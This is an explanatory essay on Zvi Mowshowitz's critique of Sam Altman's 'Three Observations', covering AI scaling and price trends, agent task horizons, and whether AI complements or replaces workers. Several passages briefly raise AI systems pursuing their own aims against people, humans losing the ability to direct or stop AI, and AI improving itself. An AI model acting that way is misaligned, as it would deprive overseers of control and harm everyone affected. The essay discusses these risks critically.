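# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Sam Altman's essay "Three Observations"

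## The essay and the reply

On 9 February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a short essay, *Three Observations*, on his personal blog. The essay makes three claims about the economics of artificial intelligence and describes a future ten years away in which machine intelligence is cheap and nearly everyone can use it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied within days, in the first part of a longer post, "The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales". He disputed little of the economics, but objected to what Altman had written about the dangers of AI, and even more to what Altman had left out.

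### The two writers

Altman was president of the start-up fund Y Combinator before he ran OpenAI. He has long speculated in public about AI and work, not always accurately. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a 2014 conference that no computer system was anywhere near good at cases needing judgment, creativity or empathy. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed him, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. According to TIME, a law firm's review for the company attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about product safety. Mowshowitz rejects Altman's account of those events, and most of what he writes about Altman shows the same distrust.

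Mowshowitz signs his posts "Zvi" and publishes them in a newsletter called *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In *Simulacra Levels, Moral Mazes, and COVID-19 with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Jarvis (2020) introduced him as a former professional trader, market maker and chief executive, and listed gaming, rationality, philosophy, economics and trading among the blog's subjects. Much of the newsletter is now about AI. Its weekly round-up of AI news reached its hundredth issue, *AI #100*, in January 2025, and issue 189 appeared in October 2026 (Zvi, 2026).

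Mowshowitz usually quotes a passage, puts the speaker's name in front of it, writes his answer underneath and goes on to the next passage. The answer may be a word of agreement or several paragraphs of argument. This format has the real merit of giving readers the original wording along with the criticism. But the criticism follows the order of the text he is answering, so readers have to piece together his overall case against Altman from a couple of dozen separate remarks.

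### The run-up

The essay was Altman's second long public statement in about five weeks. At the start of January 2025 he had published "Reflections", a look back at OpenAI's first nine years. According to Fast Company Middle East, it grew out of an interview with Bloomberg. In it, Altman discussed his dismissal and wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed definition, but according to TIME, OpenAI had long defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...". Altman thought the first AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, might "join the workforce" in 2025. He also announced that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual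 task.

Mowshowitz discussed "Reflections" in *OpenAI #10*, more calmly than he would write a month later. He thought one of Altman's passages on the firing was about as good as anyone could expect. He also allowed that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually, to give society time to adapt, had probably been good for safety on balance so far, though he did not believe that reacting to problems in present systems would be enough once superintelligence arrived. But he called the essay's silence "deafening", because Altman had claimed a direct path to AGI and given safety only two sentences, both in general terms.

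He was sharper in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, his commentary that same month on a set of OpenAI policy proposals. One of the company's security executives had written that the winner of the AI race would decide whether the future was free or repressed. Mowshowitz compared this to something a film villain would say, and joked about whether the mask was off or firmly on. He used both images again in his reply to *Three Observations*.

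### What Altman wrote

Altman opens *Three Observations* by stating OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and says that systems that "start to point to AGI" are coming into view. He calls AGI a weakly defined term and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This is a looser test than the company's older one, because "many fields" may fall well short of most of the economy, and a system could pass without being autonomous or outperforming humans.

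In a footnote to the word AGI, Altman writes that he does not mean to alter or interpret the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and that he expects the partnership to last. He calls the footnote silly but says it should forestall silly headlines. TIME reported in January 2025 that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and would lose access to its models once OpenAI achieved AGI. The agreement was not public, but it reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, then $100 billion, and left the declaration to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. Without the footnote, a casual remark by Altman that AGI was in sight could have looked like the first move in cutting off the company's largest backer. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and expected no profit before 2029,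 so AGI as the contract defined it was remote, even though Altman saw AGI as the essay defined it approaching.

He then describes AGI as, in one sense, another tool, following electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet. He also sees it as the beginning of something new, with astonishing economic growth, the prospect of curing all diseases and more time for families. He suggests that within a decade everyone on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

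Altman then makes the three observations of the title. The first is that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for investment to stop growing soon. He writes that if all this holds, the effects on society will be significant.

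Altman's main illustration is a software engineering agent that can eventually do most of what someone with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. He says it will not have the biggest new ideas, will need a great deal of human supervision, and will be surprisingly bad at some things. But he asks the reader to imagine a thousand such junior co-workers, or a million, and then the same in every field of knowledge work. He thinks AI may end up like the transistor economically, which spread into nearly every product and which hardly anyone now thinks about.

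Altman expects change to be slow at first, with people spending 2025 much as they spent 2024, falling in love and getting into fights online. In the long run he expects very large changes, including jobs that look little like today's, and he expects determination and adaptability to be worth more than before. He predicts uneven effects, with some industries barely changing and science moving much faster. He also expects many goods to become far cheaper, while luxury goods and land may become even more expensive.

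The next passage angered Mowshowitz most. Altman writes that the technical road ahead "looks fairly clear", but that public policy and collective opinion are still open questions. He says OpenAI releases products early and often partly so that society and the technology can develop together. He expects that people will need more control over the technology than they have had, including through more open-sourcing, and that safety will have to be traded against individual empowerment. He thinks some AGI safety decisions and limitations will probably be unpopular. Still, he wants the general direction to be towards empowerment, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI to watch and control their populations.

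The rest of the essay is about who benefits. Altman observes that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average but does not by itself make people more equal, and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He floats a "compute budget" that would give everyone on earth enough computing power to use a lot of AI, though he thinks simply lowering the price might be enough. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that thirteen months later he told an infrastructure conference in Washington that nobody knew what to do about the problem. Altman ends the essay optimistically, writing that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

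### First reactions

Altman published the essay on a Sunday, the day before the AI Action Summit brought heads of government and technology executives to Paris to discuss the future of AI and how to regulate it. OpenAI was also raising money, had just released its first agents, and was facing unexpected competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had matched much of ChatGPT's ability at a much lower cost.

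Early readers took different things from the essay. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) treated it as a promise to share AGI widely and highlighted the compute budget. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the claim about falling prices without comment. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, read the essay twice and was still not sure what to make of it. It seemed to him to be partly a personal post and partly an official OpenAI statement. The text supports this reading, since Altman published it on his personal blog but writes "we" and "our mission" throughout, thanks three OpenAI researchers for reviewing drafts, and adds a footnote about a company contract. Mowshowitz took the essay as a declaration of what Altman and OpenAI intended to do.

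Siegler also noticed that Altman had changed his vocabulary. In "The Intelligence Age", a similar essay from September 2024, Altman wrote about superintelligence and never mentioned AGI. In *Three Observations* he did the reverse, only a month after saying in "Reflections" that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz did not comment on the change and replied as if the subject were superintelligence. This was somewhat justified, because Altman's AGI would give each person the combined intellect of everyone in the world in 2025, which is far beyond human level.

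Like Mowshowitz, Chris Smith complained that Altman had been too cheerful. In BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025), Smith called the essay "incredibly optimistic" and thought Altman might as well have said outright that the software agent would take a person's job. Smith also gave the essay to ChatGPT, which replied that it "sidesteps the risks and challenges". But Smith was concerned about lost jobs and unequal access, while Mowshowitz was concerned about human extinction.

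### What Mowshowitz answered

Mowshowitz replied the same week, in the first of his post's three parts. The second part covers OpenAI's assurance at the Paris summit that it would design agents to complement workers, not replace them. The third covers Elon Musk's $97 billion bid for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The bid became public on 10 February, and OpenAI's board rejected it on the 14th. Mowshowitz treats it as still open, though he says nobody involved would ever accept it, so he was writing between those dates.

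Mowshowitz thinks that in all three parts, OpenAI or Altman tries to hide the main thing that is going on. In some places in the essay, he says, Altman pretends that the downsides and dangers do not exist. In others, Altman admits that people will not like them and makes clear that he will go ahead anyway. Mowshowitz adds that Altman knows better, because he once understood that building things smarter than humans is unlike any earlier technology.

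Mowshowitz calls the essay "a cartoon villain speech, if you are actually paying attention to it", and most of the reply is similarly scornful. When Altman writes that the effects on society will be significant, Mowshowitz compares this to saying that a nuclear bomb would have a significant effect on a neighbourhood's nightlife. He is calmer about the three economic claims, which he goes through quickly, granting a good deal and adding reservations. He is impatient with the virtual co-workers, which he considers the least imaginative use of the idea, and asks why Altman states so much optimism as fact rather than as a hope. He is angriest about the sentence on the clear technical road, where he accuses Altman of lying, and the safety passage that follows it, which he calls obscene. He objects that Altman never acknowledges there, even to dismiss it, that humans might lose the ability to direct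 or stop AI systems, or that AI might pose any other existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future.

Mowshowitz mostly takes this danger as given in the reply. He had been writing about it for years, and many of his readers already agreed with him. A newcomer who does not share the premise will find the tone hard to understand.

The two halves of his charge also rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether Altman mentions loss of control by reading the essay. The claim that Altman is openly defying the public depends on how one reads one vague sentence about unpopular decisions related to AGI safety. Mowshowitz rewrites it in Altman's voice as an announcement that OpenAI will put the whole species at risk against the wishes of people everywhere. Smith, writing at BGR, found the same sentence reassuring because Altman had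 brought up safety at all, though he would have liked more specifics.

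## Intelligence, cost and value: the three economic claims

Mowshowitz gives the three economic claims only about half a dozen sentences. They need a longer discussion because Altman's forecast depends on them, and they can now be tested against nearly two years of subsequent data on prices and spending.

### Intelligence as the log of resources

In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he mainly means data and computing power, both for training and for inference, which is running the trained model to get answers. If he is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds an equal step of intelligence. If one step takes spending from $10 million to $100 million, the next takes it to $1 billion.

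Altman presents this as good news because more money keeps buying predictable gains, but it also means that steady progress requires exponentially growing budgets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. That is roughly a ninetyfold increase, or just under two steps on Altman's scale, though some of the money presumably went on serving customers rather than making any one model smarter.

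Altman's evidence is the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. In the best-known ones, a model's error in predicting the next piece of text shrinks by a similar proportion with each tenfold increase in computing power. Prediction error is not the same as intelligence, so researchers usually relate the two using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work showing that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of training compute grows. Scores barely move at first, then climb steadily, then flatten as they approach 100%. Altman's straight line fits the middle of that curve. The flattening at the top may only mean that the test has become too easy.

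The size of a step also depends on which resource a company adds. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts of its o1 model's scores on a competition mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord concluded that matching the inference gain through training would take 10,000 times more computing power. Epoch AI treats that figure with caution, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and the charts contain few points. It adds that a better training method can more than double the slope of the training curve.

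Mowshowitz says only that we can learn less from the claim than we might think, even if we fully accept it. He gives no reasons, but there are several. The logarithm describes the return on more resources when methods stay fixed, but methods keep improving. It also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do with the next increase in resources, because particular abilities can change abruptly while the average score rises smoothly. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of extra inference. The formula also leaves out what Mowshowitz cares about most, whether people can control the result.

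### The falling price of a given level

Altman compares the tenfold yearly fall in cost in his second claim with Moore's law, which he states as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6 times a year. Over three years, Moore's law gives a fourfold improvement, compared with a thousandfold one at Altman's rate.

Altman's example shows a much faster price drop than his rule of tenfold a year. He says the price per token (the small piece of text by which companies measure and price model use) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Those releases were 14 to 17 months apart, depending on which ones are counted, which implies a 34- to 73-fold drop per year. At tenfold a year, the price would have dropped only 15- to 26-fold over the same period.

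The list prices of GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not show a 150-fold drop either. According to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 at first, and $2.50 and $10 after a price cut, so the drop was between fourfold and twelvefold. Altman's figure is close to the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI sold for $0.15 and $0.60. That is 200 times cheaper for input and 100 times cheaper for output, or about 143 times cheaper overall on the common assumption of three input tokens per output token. He probably had that model in mind. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at some things, including hard mathematics problems, but it is not on Epoch AI's list of models that matched GPT-4 on a broad test of general knowledge.

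That list comes from a 2025 Epoch AI study, which gives a better test of the general rule. For each of six benchmarks, Epoch fixed a score, such as the one GPT-4 had achieved, and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach it. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at a blended price of $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. The fitted trend showed the price of GPT-4's level on that test falling fortyfold each year. Across all the tests and levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the last year of data, and Epoch was unsure they would persist.

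In 2026 Epoch AI itself conceded that the study was not ideal evidence. The study used the price per token, but newer reasoning models use many more tokens because they write out long chains of working before they answer. It was also unusually vulnerable to models that score well on a public test because they have trained on its questions or similar material.

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with the first problem by pricing the whole test run, which meant multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. For the models offering the best value between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on the science questions and nearly twelvefold on competition mathematics. The estimate for a software engineering test was also about fivefold, but the data were so limited that the cost may not have fallen. Strong performance got cheaper much faster than weak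 performance, with the cost on the science questions falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Hardware explains less, since Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports much slower declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-market models, and no clear trend for flagships. But Du grouped models by price and market position rather than capability, so this method does not count the large saving when a customer switches from a flagship to an economy model that can now do the same work.

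The newest study that holds performance fixed found a rate close to Altman's. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this at six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing power and four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. They estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science questions for $0.30 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004. A single business decision may account for a factor of five in that drop. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut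 their LLM prices by up to 80%*, records that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, and that a Chinese competitor would otherwise have been better value.

Two other studies from late 2026 find slower price falls because they cover more than the cheapest model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a main estimate that list prices per token across the market, for a given capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the first seven months of 2026. The data did not establish any fall in the cost of a completed task. Almost all the savings came from new models, and the price of an existing model fell by only about 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices on a large online marketplace for models fell by about 70% a year, also through new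 models.

| Source | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest cost of a test run at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marketplace prices, adjusted for capability | about 3.3 times |
| Zhu | List prices across the market, adjusted for capability | about 1.7 times |
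| Du | List prices by market tier, economy and middle | 1.6 to 1.9 times |

Altman's tenfold estimate is therefore fair for customers who keep switching to the cheapest model that can do the job, but too high for everyone else.

Mowshowitz expected prices to fall faster than Altman's trend if capabilities kept improving, and to keep falling for a while even if capabilities mostly stalled. One good reason to expect this is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, so an advance in the largest models soon leads to a cheaper copy. Capabilities did keep improving, and the steep price falls that Gundlach and colleagues found for the strongest performance fit his reasoning. But Roodman's 13-fold decline is only a little above Altman's tenfold, and because it is an average that starts two years before the essay, it does not show that the decline sped up afterwards.

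Bills can stay level or rise even as the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, because people wanted better results and got them from larger models that reason for longer. Altman was right that cheaper AI would bring far more use. Weekly traffic on the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

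### Value and investment

The third claim is that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". Mowshowitz finds socioeconomic value an oddly narrow way to think about superintelligence, but even within that framing, much of the argument depends on the claim. If each step of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, the spending makes sense only if the value of each step grows at least as fast.

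Let R be resources and I be intelligence, with I = log₁₀ R as in the first claim. The table shows three possible formulas for value, V.

| R | I | V = 2^I | V = 10^I | V = 10^(I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

All three have very different implications for spending, although each looks impressive when plotted against intelligence. If value doubles with each step, it falls further behind cost, and if it rises tenfold, it only keeps pace. The last column is super-exponential, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed rate of compounding, and the return on each unit of resources climbs from 1 to 100 to a million. Altman claims more than he needs to, since an ordinary exponential would also grow faster than cost if value rose more than tenfold per step. He offers no data for any of these curves.

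Mowshowitz replies that the claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence may or may not be correct, because "linear" intelligence is hard to define. The objection is stronger than his brief wording suggests. Suppose we measure intelligence as J = I² instead of I. Every model keeps its place in the ranking, but the super-exponential formula 10^(I²) becomes 10^J, an ordinary exponential. Whether value is super-exponential therefore depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and nobody has agreed on one.

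Real measurements have the same problem. The evaluation group METR scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent progress on this scale at about tenfold a year, which is exponential growth in hours but linear growth in the logarithm of hours. Zhu built a capability scale from benchmark scores and had a similar difficulty. Removing six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under two of the statistical methods it cut the contribution of improving capability to the price index by about half. Researchers can therefore agree on which of two models is better and still disagree widely about how much better it is.

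If Altman defined intelligence as the logarithm of resources, the third claim would have a definite meaning, that value grows faster than any fixed power of spending. But the first claim would become true by definition and would no longer be an observation about the world.

Mowshowitz also objects that many tasks require only a certain level of intelligence. In many human jobs, he points out, a genius is at best slightly more efficient than a competent person. Buyers in 2026 often behaved as if he were right. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate spending firm Ramp, who says that fairly cheap models can do a lot of work and that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Marketplace data from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the level of intelligence needed varies by task. In programming,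 the typical leading model lost half its share of use in about nine weeks as newer ones arrived, while leading models in translation lost no share, perhaps because they were already good enough.

Mowshowitz concedes, however, that for some other purposes returns become dramatic, even super-exponential, once a system passes the necessary threshold. Closing the one fatal gap in a mathematical proof, for example, may turn a proof worth little into one worth a great deal. But a single jump does not make a super-exponential curve. For Altman's claim to hold, rising intelligence would have to keep unlocking new tasks, each set worth far more than the last, quickly enough to outweigh all the tasks where competence suffices. This is possible, but neither Altman nor Mowshowitz shows that it happens.

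Altman sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future" because of the supposed growth in value. Mowshowitz does not challenge this inference, but he could have. Investors' returns depend on the revenue a technology earns, while most of its value may go to the people who use it. Altman's second claim makes this more likely, because a company can charge a high price for a new ability only until somebody else sells it for a tenth as much.

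Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of marketplace revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in its first year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of what it lost. Total marketplace revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, which made up for most of the loss, so the median leading model still on sale at the end of the year was earning only 8% less. This offset depends on customers' total spending continuing to grow rapidly.

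By late 2026 that was in doubt. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token use had risen for two months in a row among businesses tracked by Ramp, while their spending on tokens had not. In November Phillips found a widening gap between what AI cost to supply and what companies could charge for it, and thought sustained profits were unlikely soon.

Investment kept growing all the same. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud providers to spend about $325 billion on capital projects in 2025. Phillips reports that the largest such companies were on track to spend $800 billion in 2026, and that Goldman Sachs forecast another $1.1 trillion for 2027. Altman's near-term prediction has held up so far. His reason for it is much less certain, because companies may also spend heavily out of fear of falling behind or because they misjudge future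 profits.

The spending could be worthwhile for society and still disappoint shareholders. In the market model Zhang and colleagues use, the revenue a new AI model takes from its rivals is only about three quarters as large as the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. On those assumptions, they conclude that the race to build better models attracts too little investment.

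## Tool, co-worker or competitor: what AGI agents would be

How investors and workers fare will also depend on what AGI turns out to be. In *Three Observations*, Altman describes it first as a tool and then as a colleague, while Mowshowitz thinks it will be a competitor.

As a tool, AGI would resemble electricity or the computer, which do nothing until somebody uses them. Altman concedes that in another sense "this time it's different", but he lists only beneficial differences, and Mowshowitz complains that Altman only means this time is better.

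As a colleague, AGI would be an agent, but one that still answers to a person.

Mowshowitz adds a "third sense", in which AI is by default already moving from tool to agent, and then to entities that outcompete people at everything except being human. He supports the first step by observing that many users turn a model into an agent as soon as they know how. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to keep AI a tool by selling it as one. The step from agent to competitor needs more argument, partly because "competitor" can mean two things. AI systems might pursue their own aims against ours, which would be a loss of control. Or they might do exactly what their owners want and still put people out of work, because firms that use agents can underbid those that employ people. Mowshowitz fears both, but his argument about jobs depends only on the second.

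### The virtual software engineer

Mowshowitz says Altman's example of the junior software engineer is what people picture if they use as little imagination as possible and leave everything else in the world the same.

This is a little unfair, since Altman also imagines a million such workers, and more in every field of knowledge work. But the larger number strengthens Mowshowitz's point. If each agent needed just one hour of supervision a week, a million of them would need 25,000 full-time human supervisors. A company could avoid that only by letting the agents work almost unsupervised or supervise one another, and either way they wouldn't be much like junior colleagues.

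Agents have already changed the workplace at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. These figures measure running time, not useful output. But attendance also fell at the office hours where teams helped colleagues with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

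Whether agents have reached the level Altman described depends on which tasks they are doing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

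p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In March 2025, a month after Altman's essay, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the record at about five hours in January 2026 and about 12 hours soon afterwards, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the second figure. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

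On this measure, agents took less than two years to pass the "couple of days" that Altman set as the length of his engineer's tasks. However, most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, and the models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But the models were improving at this too. Faisal notes that one recent model came out "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier all had been clearly below it.

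Agents also do much worse on the work that OpenAI's own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's 50% standard, the horizon inside OpenAI is therefore a few hours rather than a week. The results were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference.

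Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applied a stricter standard of 80% success. According to Faisal, this gave horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. One likely reason for the gap is that work tasks often come with incomplete instructions and no automatic way to check the answer.

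Altman's caveats have therefore held up well. He said the agent would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others", which fits OpenAI's figures. He also said it would need supervision, and at OpenAI people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. He said it would not have the biggest new ideas, which fits open-ended research better than mathematics or coding, where computers can check the answers and training has brought rapid gains.

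Mowshowitz expects such limits to disappear soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. AI that can fully take over its own improvement may be less than a year away, by what he calls a naive extrapolation.

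### The two predictions for 2035

Altman writes that in a decade "perhaps" everyone on earth will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. Mowshowitz replies that this is impossible because the atoms for it are not available, though he adds that he knows what Altman is presumably trying to say.

His objection works for some accomplishments and not for others. Eight billion people cannot each build a new city or a fleet of rockets, however clever their advisers are. Altman partly concedes this later in the essay, when he says that land and a few other limited resources may become far more expensive. But writing good software or working out a treatment for a rare disease needs few physical resources. An ordinary person in 2035 could surpass today's best at such things, just as an ordinary person with a phone can now look up more than any scholar could in 1900. Altman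 compares people in 2035 with someone living today, not with each other, so it is natural to read him as talking about what people could accomplish in absolute terms.

The word "impactful" is a problem, however, because much of the influence of today's most powerful people is relative. Presidents have it because other people follow their orders, and investors because they have money that others lack. Not everyone can have that kind of influence at once, so Altman's prediction is defensible for what people can discover or design, but not for what they can command. His "perhaps" accounts for doubts about whether the technology will arrive in time, but not for physical impossibility.

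The essay closes with a bolder prediction, that anyone in 2035 "should" be able to marshal the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025, and that everyone should have "unlimited genius" to direct. If eight billion people each commanded the equivalent of eight billion minds, the total would be 64 billion billion minds, and human thought would be about one part in eight billion of it. Mowshowitz asks how people could stay in control of such a world, and how anyone would dare to make an important decision rather than hand it to an AI.

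Nobody would have to force people to hand their decisions to AGI agents. People who keep overruling a much better adviser will usually do worse, and most will learn to stop. The best reply is that people can delegate without giving up control. They might let AI decide how to pursue their goals but still choose the goals themselves, much as patients let surgeons decide how to operate but still decide whether to have the operation. But patients can roughly tell whether a surgeon is serving them, and can ask another surgeon if they are unsure. It would be much harder to check on advisers that outthink everyone who might check them, and Altman does not explain how people would do it.

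Mowshowitz also asks what happens when people direct their geniuses to fight each other. Altman says only that people will find "new ways to compete". In a lawsuit or an election, equally capable geniuses may largely cancel each other out, so each side would have to keep paying for one just to avoid falling behind. They may not cancel out in a cyberattack, because the attacker has to find only one weakness while the defender has to protect them all.

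Finally, Mowshowitz asks how many people "anyone" will include in 2035. He may mean how many will have access to this genius, or how many will still be alive. Altman does address access by proposing ways to share computing power.

### Complements and substitutes

An AI system complements workers if it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does the work instead. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, at the Paris summit, called building complements a "design choice". OpenAI (2025) had announced an event on the economics of AI for its visit to Paris. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, similarly said that spring, in New India Abroad's *AI a ‘complement’ not ‘replacement’*, that AI's brightest future is as a tool that makes people better at their work and replaces only work they do not want. Fox News (2025) reports, however, that in Paris Altman offered software agents as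 an example of how companies could do "way more with way less".

Mowshowitz thinks the "design choice" is no plan at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that remains in control of its AGI can choose to build complements.
2. Substitutes make more money, so other developers will rush to build them.
3. Any person, company or country that keeps humans in the work will lose to rivals that do not.
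4. One developer's restraint therefore affects who sells substitutes, but not whether anyone sells them.
5. Only international coordination could prevent this, so a company that is serious about complements has to call for it.

An agent that helps a worker can make more money than one that replaces her. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and produces work worth $300,000. An agent that replaces her saves her employer up to $200,000. An agent that doubles her output is worth $300,000, if the employer can sell the extra work. On these figures, helping her is worth more than replacing her whenever it raises her output by more than two thirds. But once an agent can do the whole job alone, the employer can run as many copies as it likes, and the engineer keeps her job only if she still adds more than her salary.

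In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*, Chatterji also says that cheaper software could mean more work for engineers, because people may buy more of something when its price falls. In The Star's *AI won’t be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says* (2026), he adds that AI will not necessarily take over every task it can help with. Both points are reasonable, but they do not support the idea that OpenAI can choose by design whether an agent helps workers or replaces them. If the same coding agent helps one engineer and replaces another, the employer decides which happens, and OpenAI cannot settle that when it designs the agent.

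The claim that firms with humans in the loop will lose still appears false for much long or open-ended work, judging by OpenAI's intervention figures. If agents keep improving, it will become true one task at a time. The timing is disputed. A Carnegie Endowment review (2026) distinguishes the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over about a decade, from the "patient", who expect AI to take several decades both to displace workers and to complement them. Mowshowitz's argument is much stronger on the alarmed timetable, because on the patient one governments would have years to respond.

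The economist Daron Acemoglu, who also attended the summit, offers the best reason to think that a response could work. He argued in Project Syndicate that AI could complement human abilities but was developing in a different direction, and he welcomed the discussion in Paris of how to steer it. Another economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, suggests ways to steer it in OpenAI's *Making AI Work For Everyone*, including education, taxes and the design of AI itself. For example, a government that taxes employers more for hiring a person than for running a machine encourages them to replace people even where the machine is no better, and it can change those taxes without other countries' agreement.

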